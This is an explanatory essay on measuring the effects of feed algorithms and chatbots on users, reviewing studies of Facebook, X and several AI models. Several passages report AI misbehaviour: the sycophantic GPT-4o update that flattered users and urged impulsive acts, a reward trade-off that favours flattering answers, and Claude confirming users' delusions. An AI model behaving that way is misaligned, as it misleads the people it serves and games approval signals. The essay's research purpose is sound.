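People have long managed to deal with each other despite being black boxes themselves. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the geneticist Simon Myers point out that nobody can inspect the roughly 100 billion neurons in a colleague's head. Instead, people ask the colleague for reasons, put hypothetical cases to her, and object when she contradicts herself. Chater and Myers conclude that explanation happens between agents. They propose that users question an AI system in the same way throughout its use, while specialists continue to study its internals for safety.

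People understand each other's reasons partly because they are built alike. If a colleague says she snapped at someone because she was tired, her listeners know from experience how tiredness affects them. A chatbot can produce the same sentence even if nothing in its computation corresponds to being tired.

Chater and Myers accept this difference but think it matters less than it seems, because people's accounts of themselves are unreliable too. Psychologists have found that people often confabulate, inventing plausible reasons for their behaviour without intending to deceive anyone. Chater and Myers argue that social life works anyway because other people test those reasons.

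That answers only part of the objection, because people also rely on what they have in common with other people when they choose what to test. They know that a salesman may exaggerate and that a tired doctor may miss something, so they know what to ask. Few travellers would think to ask a chatbot whether it had left out direct flights to Hawaii because it guessed that the user was poor.

Asking a model what it would do is also a weaker test than changing the question and seeing what it does. The Oversight Board put other leaders' names in the request and found that Claude's stated rule against flyers about political figures did not exist. Swapping the men and women in the question likewise showed that GPT-5.2 did not follow its stated principle about active measures. Chater and Myers recommend both methods but warn that a system could pass every such check and still be unreliable or deceptive.

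An exchange also requires the user to keep asking. The Stanford study of Claude's users found that people often correct it after a poor first attempt. But a wrong answer that sounds right gives them no reason to. In Kim's experiment, people said they would ask a follow-up question about 65 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation, but only 28 per cent of those with one. A fluent explanation can therefore end the exchange that Chater and Myers rely on.

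### An experiment that would settle the question

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways for human oversight to work. People can take over when a system fails, detect its errors, or work with it to get better results than either would alone. An experiment on explanations should measure the last two, along with how well people predict the system, because success at one doesn't guarantee success at another.

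Suppose researchers recruited people who check insurance claims for a living and gave them a current model's recommendations. One group would work without the model. The researchers would assign everyone else by chance to see the recommendation with one of the following:

- nothing else
- the model's own explanation
- an explanation of the same recommendation by a different model
- the exact passages of the policy and claim needed to check it
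- a display of what the model had inferred about the customer, read from its activations with probes.

Each person would judge 100 claims over several weeks, long enough for the novelty to wear off, and the model would be wrong about ten of the claims. The researchers would count how often people accepted right and wrong recommendations, and compare each group's accuracy with the model's accuracy alone and the people's accuracy without the model. They would also change a detail in some claims and ask people to predict the model's new recommendation.

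The groups would have to be much larger than those in most existing studies. Each group would need to make about 1,600 judgements of wrong recommendations for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 50 to 45 per cent. That means at least 160 people per group, and probably more, since one person's judgements tend to be similar.

Comparing the two written explanations would show whether the model's own explanation helps by informing users or only by persuading them. If it worked no better than another model's explanation, its value would not come from information the model has about its own workings. If the passages worked best, companies could help users most by making answers easier to check. There would be a strong case for showing users a model's internals only if the display helped them reject wrong recommendations that they had missed with the passages.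 Even if the display did poorly, engineers with more time and training might be able to use the same information to repair the model.

An outside laboratory could run most of this with any commercial chatbot, but it would need the company's cooperation or a model that anyone can download for the display.

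## Can a feed's effect on its users be measured without the company's help?

A social media company can change some users' feeds at random and record what those users do next. Outsiders must either persuade the company to do this for them or recruit volunteers and alter their feeds without its help. Researchers have used both approaches to test whether feed algorithms change people's political views, and the results seemed to conflict. Experiments that Meta helped run on Facebook and Instagram detected no effect, while an independent experiment on X detected one.

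### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Meta worked with 17 outside academics, led by Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, on research about the 2020 US presidential election. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports Meta's assurance that it could not restrict or alter the findings. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, one of the project's papers, discloses that Meta paid for the research. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

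Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports nearly 200,000 participants. They joined through an invitation in their feeds, and only about 1.3 per cent of the Facebook users who saw it accepted. The participants were also unusually heavy users. According to Scimex, those who kept the ordinary feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platform each day than the average American who used it at least monthly.

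*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of the feed algorithm in a randomized experiment. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some participants kept their usual feed, while others saw the newest posts first. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political content. On Facebook, their share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half.

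After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, polarisation over policy, or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party. Two further experiments in the project also did not measurably reduce polarisation. One hid all reshared posts, and the other cut what people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

In July 2026 the project reported that removing untrustworthy sources from people's feeds did not measurably change their beliefs. A misinformation researcher warned in the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that large platforms might use the finding to exonerate themselves.

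Stroud and Tucker interpreted the first results more cautiously. In the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, they said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. A few months might have been too short to change them, or the platforms might have been part of people's lives for too long.

### Emergency changes during the experiment

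After the election, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's feed algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, count 63 of these "break-glass" measures and object that the published study did not report them. The people who kept the algorithmic feed were the study's comparison group, so Meta had changed that group's feed partway through the study.

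Using another dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent in this period. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24 per cent drop, and did so throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm's share relative to the chronological feed would have been

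(1 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.78

The ordinary algorithm would then have shown 22 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, about half the published difference. This figure is rough because the measures covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

The journal *Science*, which had published the study, ran an editorial about the criticism. According to the Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial said that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but critics consider that too general. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which responds to two of the study's authors, points out that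 none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

The dispute most directly affects the finding about untrustworthy content, but it also weakens the finding about attitudes. If Facebook's ordinary algorithm made people more hostile and the emergency version did not, a comparison with the emergency version could miss the effect. The experiment ran for about 40 days before the election, but the public does not know exactly when most of the changes took effect, so outsiders cannot separate the results from before and after them.

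Meta had an obvious reason for the changes, unrelated to the study. Still, Bagchi and colleagues note that a company that knows researchers are studying its algorithm could adjust it to look better. Researchers who work with the company get a much larger sample, but they have to trust it to tell them what it changed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between a "For you" tab, which the algorithm fills, and a "Following" tab, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Gauthier and colleagues saw that they could run an experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to stay on one tab. Their study, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

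The survey company YouGov recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. They answered a first survey in July 2023 and were then randomly assigned to one of the two feeds. About seven weeks later, 4,965 of them completed a second survey. About 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore switched some people from each feed to the other and left the rest where they were. The researchers compared people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. The differences, in percentage points, were as follows.

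| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. The Republican priorities included inflation, immigration and crime.

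The size of the effects is uncertain because only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed. For the investigations of Trump, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points. A study with so many questions might also find a few differences by chance, so the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. The index moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which would rarely happen by chance.

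The finding that switching the algorithm off had no effect is better established, because three times as many people had started with it on. In that group, the margin of error for the question about Trump was under three points, so a fall as large as the 5.5-point rise would have been easy to see.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions about current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than seven weeks to change. The opinion shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

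### Why switching off can miss an effect

Gauthier and colleagues offered participants extra money to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, to find out what the algorithm was promoting. 784 people ran it after the first survey and 599 after the second. Because the extension recorded both feeds for the same person, differences between users could not distort the comparison.

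Conservative posts made up 14.6 per cent of the chronological feed and 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic one. The algorithm also raised the share of posts from political activists from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent and lowered that of news outlets from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, which is unsurprising in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

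People then began to follow some of the accounts that the algorithm had shown them. The researchers had permission to check whom 2,387 participants followed. Those who had switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed. As a result, even their "Following" tab contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they still saw posts from them.

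Suppose an algorithm permanently changes the opinions of 5 of every 100 new users in their first few months. Years later, researchers switch the algorithm off for half of the users. Because 5 per cent of the users in each half have already been persuaded, the researchers find no difference between the halves, even though the algorithm did change people's opinions.

The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram switched the algorithm off for people who had been using it. It found no effect on their opinions, and neither did Gauthier and colleagues when they ran the same sort of test on X. The two studies appear to conflict only because Gauthier and colleagues also tested switching the algorithm on. Meta's researchers did not, so nobody knows whether that would have changed minds on Facebook.

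Experiments in which people leave a platform give this explanation some support, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation. In another, leaving Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 election reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the effect fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

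A different explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm. They were somewhat older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such traits, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control. Randomly assigning new users to their first feed would remove this doubt.

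### What X's source code could have shown

A few months before the experiment, X had published parts of its recommender code, which ranked posts by predicted engagement. Anyone who read it could have guessed that posts in the algorithmic feed would be more popular. Those posts averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

The conservative tilt would have been much harder to foresee. A formula that rewards likes and replies does not mention politics, so its political effect depends on what people were posting in the summer of 2023, who responded to it, and what the learned models had picked up from earlier responses. Someone with the trained models, the users' histories and every available post could have reconstructed the feeds and measured the tilt. But they still could not have learned from the code whom people would start to follow or what they would think of Zelensky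 seven weeks later. *Algorithmic displacement of social trust* quotes a related remark from 2021 by the social scientist Dean Eckles, who said that working out what a ranking algorithm amplifies is "not a trivial task that platforms have simply neglected."

Complete code would be more useful for explaining why the tilt arose. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever holds attention, which in this case happened to be conservative content. X might instead have favoured conservatives on purpose. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both predict the same feeds and changes in opinion. Earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before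 Musk bought the company, so his ownership cannot be the whole explanation.

### Reordering posts with a browser extension

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X offered. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the algorithmic feed themselves. Their browser extension intercepted posts before they appeared and sent them to the researchers' server. A language model there checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. If a post expressed at least four, the server could change its position before returning the feed. The process added about three seconds when someone first opened X.

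The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. The feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. That comparison makes a small shift sound large, and both confidence intervals come close to zero. Still, the two groups moved in opposite directions, as expected if the posts were the cause. Most participants also said they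 had not noticed any effect on their feeds, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This experiment changed affective polarisation, but switching X's whole algorithm on or off had not. One likely reason is that the extension was much more selective. It cut exposure to the hostile posts by 91 per cent, whereas moving between X's two feeds changes the amount of entertainment, news and politics all at once. The result may also be a short-lived reaction, because Piccardi and colleagues asked about people's feelings during the experiment and the day after it ended. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey.

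The two studies measured different things. Piccardi and colleagues showed that a feed could make people feel slightly warmer or colder towards the other party. They did not compare X's algorithm with having no algorithm, so their result cannot show how much hostility X's own ranking causes.

### The cost of independence

These experiments cost little by the standards of a large platform. Piccardi and colleagues paid each participant $20 for completing the study, about $25,000 in total, plus smaller fees for screening. Platforms rarely cooperate with researchers, and Tucker and Allen's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* presents the method as a possible solution.

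Outsiders do have less control. The extension worked only in two desktop browsers. On one of the two recruitment sites, 4,293 people began the screening but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mostly because others were using a phone or an unsupported browser. The extension could not access posts that X had left out of a feed, so the researchers had to take the extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds. It also depended on X's own ranking, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that X could have changed its algorithm during their study without their knowledge, just as Meta changed Facebook's.

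Sample size is another difficulty. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect, a simple two-group experiment needs roughly

people per group = 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

Detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations requires 1,600 people per group, and detecting one of 0.05 requires 6,400. Researchers need fewer people if they also use participants' answers from before the experiment, as Gauthier and colleagues did. Meta could recruit enough people for either study with an invitation in the feed, while outsiders have to find and pay each participant.

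Researchers can gain more control by building the feed themselves. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady (2026) planned to recruit 1,600 people to Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply the ranking algorithm, and randomly assign them to a feed that maximised engagement, a chronological feed or one with a more balanced mix of posts. The journal's referees liked this control, but some doubted that groups of about 530 people were large enough to detect effects as small as those in earlier studies. One referee also noted that participants would use new, anonymous accounts without their friends, family or colleagues, who are a large part of why people use social media.

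### Effects that spread to other people

All these experiments assigned individuals to conditions, including the ones that Meta helped to run. A person on a chronological feed still sees posts that her friends found through the algorithm and shared, so the algorithm continues to affect her. Statisticians call this spillover. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, argue that it usually makes an algorithm's effect look smaller than it is. In simple terms,

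difference between the two groups = direct effect
effect of changing everyone's feed = direct effect + effect through other people

Friends affect both groups about equally, so their influence cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's.

Comparing users who have a feature with users who don't can miss most of the feature's effect, because it leaves out the effect on users' friends. Facebook once ran an experiment in which some users could tell their friends that they had voted and see how many others had. The feature directly produced about 60,000 extra votes, and the researchers estimated another 280,000 among those users' friends. A comparison of the two groups alone would have captured less than a fifth of the total.

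Meta's feed experiments may have missed much of the feed's effect in the same way. When they reduced posts from like-minded sources, the remaining posts still came from friends whose own feeds had not changed. But this doesn't make a finding of no effect evidence of a large one. Influence through other people can also weaken an effect, for example if a wave of angry posts provokes a campaign against them, so the size of the spillover has to be measured.

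### Years of exposure and what people post

Seven weeks is long for an experiment but short compared with how long people use a social network. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short experiments to a two-week study of smokers who quit. The smokers would become irritable and gain weight, and a researcher who stopped there might conclude that smoking was good for them. A feed's effects could likewise grow, fade or reverse after the final survey. The people who switched X's algorithm on might have become steadily more conservative, or they might have tired of the activists and unfollowed them.

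An experiment with a few thousand people also leaves almost everyone else's posts unchanged. Piccardi and colleagues counted how often their participants posted and replied, and found no significant difference between the groups. That is little evidence of how a new algorithm would affect the politicians, activists and journalists who write much of what people read. Suppose a campaigner has 100,000 followers, and 20 of them are in an experiment that hides hostile posts. She has no reason to write differently. If X hid hostile posts from everyone, she would lose much of her audience unless she changed her tone, and her calmer posts would reach people who had never noticed the new ranking. Researchers who reorder existing posts therefore learn only part of what a new algorithm would do, because people would also change what they post.

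### Assigning whole communities

Companies already have a way to measure spillover when they test new features. They divide users into communities whose members mostly interact with one another, then randomly assign each whole community to a version of the feed, so most of a person's friends have the same version as she does. If a fifth of the posts she sees come from outside her community, the comparison will miss roughly a fifth of the spillover, but an experiment that assigned individuals would miss nearly all of it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that social media companies have known about the spillover problem for decades, yet the academic studies with Meta still assigned individuals.

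The disadvantage is that people in the same community tend to be alike, so each additional member adds less information. Researchers can estimate the loss with

effective sample = people surveyed / (1 + (people surveyed per community − 1) × ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how similar people in a community are on the outcome, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). Suppose a platform assigned half of 1,000 communities, each with 500 people, to a changed feed, and researchers surveyed 20 people in every community. If ρ were 0.02, the 20,000 answers would be as informative as about 14,500 from unrelated people, which is enough to detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations. However, the platform would have to change 250,000 people's feeds.

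A better experiment would also start with people who had never used the algorithm and follow them for at least a year. The platform could assign communities of new users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed when they joined. After a year, it could switch the algorithm off in half of the communities that had it. Comparing the two feeds during the first year would measure the algorithm's effect on people, and comparing the communities after the switch would measure how much of that effect remains without the algorithm. The platform would have to keep both feeds stable or tell the researchers about every change.

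To find out how an algorithm changes what people post, researchers would need to record users' posts as well as their opinions. Comparing local communities would be enough to study ordinary users, but national politicians write for the whole country. To measure their response, a platform could introduce a new algorithm in different countries at different times, in a random order. Researchers would have far fewer countries than communities to compare, so they could detect only a large effect.

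Outsiders can run smaller versions of these experiments. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to one on Reddit, which is divided into separate forums, and to an ongoing trial on teenagers' mental health that assigns groups rather than individuals. Researchers could also recruit whole school years or sports clubs and have every member install the same browser extension. But outsiders could not hold a platform's algorithm constant for a year or decide what feed its new users see. The EU's Digital Services Act would not let them do this, since it covers only data a platform already has.

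## Can a chatbot's effect on its users be seen in its conversations?

Chatbot users type out their worries, plans and complaints, and the company keeps a copy. People scrolling through a feed rarely write down what they think of it, so researchers have to survey them. If chatbot conversations show how the chatbot affects people, a company can look for harm in data it already holds. Otherwise, someone also has to track the users themselves over time.

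### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

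OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automatic tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who talked with the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against the users' approval, and it decided to release the update.

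OpenAI believes that several changes to the training combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In this stage of training, a program scores the model's answers on several measures and makes high-scoring answers more likely. In simplified form,

total reward = weight 1 × main score + weight 2 × user approval

An honest answer might have a main score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.3, while a flattering answer has 0.6 and 0.9. If the main score has a weight of 0.8 and approval has 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.70 to 0.66. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.60. A developer can therefore accidentally make a chatbot flattering by giving approval more weight. The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that helped cause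 it.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback after the release, and within two days it could tell that something was wrong. Records of real use can therefore quickly show a sudden change in a model's behaviour, once enough people are using it. They are less likely to show what later happened to someone who quit a job that weekend because ChatGPT encouraged it.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. None of the promised changes involved following users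 for weeks or months. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of its release process.

### Failures that users do not mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026) argue in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* that a company that waits for complaints will miss most of a chatbot's mistakes. They call a failure invisible if something went wrong but the user gave no obvious sign of it. To count such failures, they took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. Three language models tagged each conversation with signals, such as a user expressing frustration or the chatbot accepting a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged from these signals alone whether there had been a failure and whether the user had shown it.

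| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

In many of the invisible failures, the user left the conversation. In others, the chatbot answered a slightly different question from the one the user meant, or confidently gave a wrong answer that the user accepted.

The 79 per cent is high partly because 63 per cent of the conversations contained only one message from the user, and someone who leaves after the first answer cannot complain in the conversation. Among longer conversations, 50 per cent of failures were invisible, which is still high.

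A bigger weakness is that nobody asked the users whether they got what they wanted. A person who leaves without comment may be disappointed or satisfied. Potts and Sudhof also had GPT-5.4 judge a sample of 10,000 conversations from the lists of signals, and it agreed with Claude in 94 per cent of cases. When the two models read the conversations instead, agreement fell to 86 per cent. High agreement shows that the models applied the definitions consistently, but both could be wrong about what the user wanted.

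The conversations are also old, from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the single questions to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent, which is good evidence of progress. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this means little because no user saw the new answers, so none could object.

Even a reply can be hard to interpret. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* examined 368,644 replies to answers that contained a claim or recommendation the user could have checked. In 28.7 per cent of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. The researchers labelled the rest "accepting", but this means only that the user carried on without doing either. The records don't show whether the user clicked on a source or searched elsewhere, so someone who checked the answer in another window looks the same as someone who believed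 it at once.

### Conversations that may undermine a user's judgement

Some harmful conversations contain no mistake that the user would recognise. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such conversations among 1.5 million from one week on Claude.ai in December 2025, using Anthropic's analysis tool Clio. The study covered three patterns: Claude could be distorting the user's view of reality, the user could be leaving moral judgements to Claude, or the user could be letting Claude decide or script important personal actions. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each pattern.

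Severe potential to distort reality was the most common severe rating, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The false belief usually started with the user, who might suspect, for example, that colleagues and the police were following him. Claude emphatically confirmed the suspicion, and the user then built on it and sought more confirmation.

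The risk also depended on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one pattern, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development.

These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that the larger model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level in all but the severe cases. Because the harm is so rare, even a few false alarms per thousand conversations would make the rate several times too high.

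The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in another 0.018 per cent. Some had sent Claude's wording to a partner or relative and then written that they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets a message has no particular reason to return to the conversation and say so. Others may never realise that Claude misled them.

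Users' ratings did not separate the harmful conversations from the good ones. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three patterns received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. This makes sense because people can't report a deception they haven't noticed, though they can report regret. It also helps explain how GPT-4o's flattery could pass a test based on approval. Still, users chose which conversations to rate, and they may have liked something else about those conversations.

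The share of rated conversations with these patterns rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude might have changed, its users might have become more willing to confide in it, or more vulnerable people might have started leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they analysed each conversation separately. Following the same people throughout the year would help to show whether users' behaviour had changed or the users were different people.

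### What people did afterwards

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute recruited 2,302 people in the UK and had most of them talk to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes, about their health, career or relationships. A comparison group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent of participants answered a second survey.

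In the groups that discussed personal problems, 75.6 per cent of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Even among those who called their problem very severe, 62 per cent had done so. The people who received advice were no better off in the longer run than those who chatted about hobbies.

Only 0.09 per cent of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter replaced those before anyone saw them. From the transcripts alone, a reviewer could have concluded that the advice was safe, but could not have known that most people would act on it or that it would help them so little.

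The 75.6 per cent figure needs some caution, because 59.5 per cent of the hobby group also said they had followed advice. Participants evidently counted small suggestions, such as trying a new recipe, as well as serious ones. They also reported their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they had seen a doctor or applied for a job.

Changes of opinion are even harder to read from a transcript. Someone who writes "good point" may be unmoved, and someone who argues to the end may change her mind the next day. Persuasion experiments therefore ask for people's opinions before and after a conversation and compare them with a group that had a different conversation or none:

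effect = change in the persuasion group − change in the comparison group

If support for a tax rises from 50 to 56 points in the group that hears the chatbot's arguments and from 50 to 52 in the group that doesn't, the arguments added four points. Reading the conversations alone wouldn't reveal this, because the other two points might have come from the news.

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had chatbots tailor political arguments to each person's demographic details or starting opinion. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that this had only a small effect compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's personality or politics influenced them significantly more than generic ones. The results are compatible if tailoring helps a little and other changes help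 more. In that case, outsiders could learn a good deal about a model's persuasive power by testing it on recruited volunteers, without access to its real users' personal data.

### How a month of use differs from a first impression

Companies often judge a chatbot by how people rate a single conversation. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether such ratings hold up over a month. They steered the activations of Llama-3.1-70B, which anyone can download, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned one version to each of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

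In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points. People became sadder each week about their conversations ending, and the increase was faster among those with a warm version. The first four rows below are averages over the month, and the others come from the final survey.

| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
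|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points |
| Likeable | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

A company that compared the versions on the first day would have picked a warm one. After a month, the warm versions had made people more attached but no healthier, and had lost much of their initial appeal. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

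A company can't easily tell that person from a satisfied customer by looking at usage records, since both come back every day. If it asked users for repeated ratings, it would see their enjoyment fade, but it would need surveys to learn about their health. The experiment can't show whether people would have kept returning by choice, because the researchers scheduled the sessions.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which lasted about as long and found smaller effects. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. After accounting for how long people talked, voice users were slightly less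 lonely than text users, with coefficients of −0.04 and −0.03 on a four-point scale. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the expressive one, on a five-point scale. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06) than those who chose their own.

Controlling for time spent talking makes the comparison of voice with text harder to interpret. People with the expressive voice talked for 6.16 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.35 for text, so the extra time was partly an effect of the voice. If longer conversations make people more dependent, controlling for time leaves some of the voice's harm out of the comparison.

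People in the study who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but the study did not randomly assign how long they talked. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people who were already lonelier used the chatbot more. They could not adjust for events during the month, such as a breakup, that might have led someone both to feel lonelier and to talk to ChatGPT more. To test whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to vary the amount of use at random, for example by giving some people a daily limit.

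### What would have happened without the chatbot

Participants in the MIT experiment were slightly less lonely on average by the end, and they also socialised less. Because everyone in the study used ChatGPT, either change might have come from the chatbot or from holidays and the time of year. Such a study can measure the effect of a voice or a topic by assigning it at random, but it can't measure the effect of having a chatbot at all.

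A more recent experiment has the same gap. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days in 2026. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a summary of a personal questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. A tester who talks to a chatbot only once may therefore misjudge it, even with a realistic user profile. Answering the same survey every day might also have caused part of the change, and a group that answered the surveys without using a chatbot would have helped to measure this.

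*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned people to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks. The main finding, stated in the title, concerns people's interactions with each other, which a chatbot's records leave out. If a woman talks to a chatbot about her sister and later finds her sister harder to talk to on the phone, the company may have a record of the chat but not of the call.

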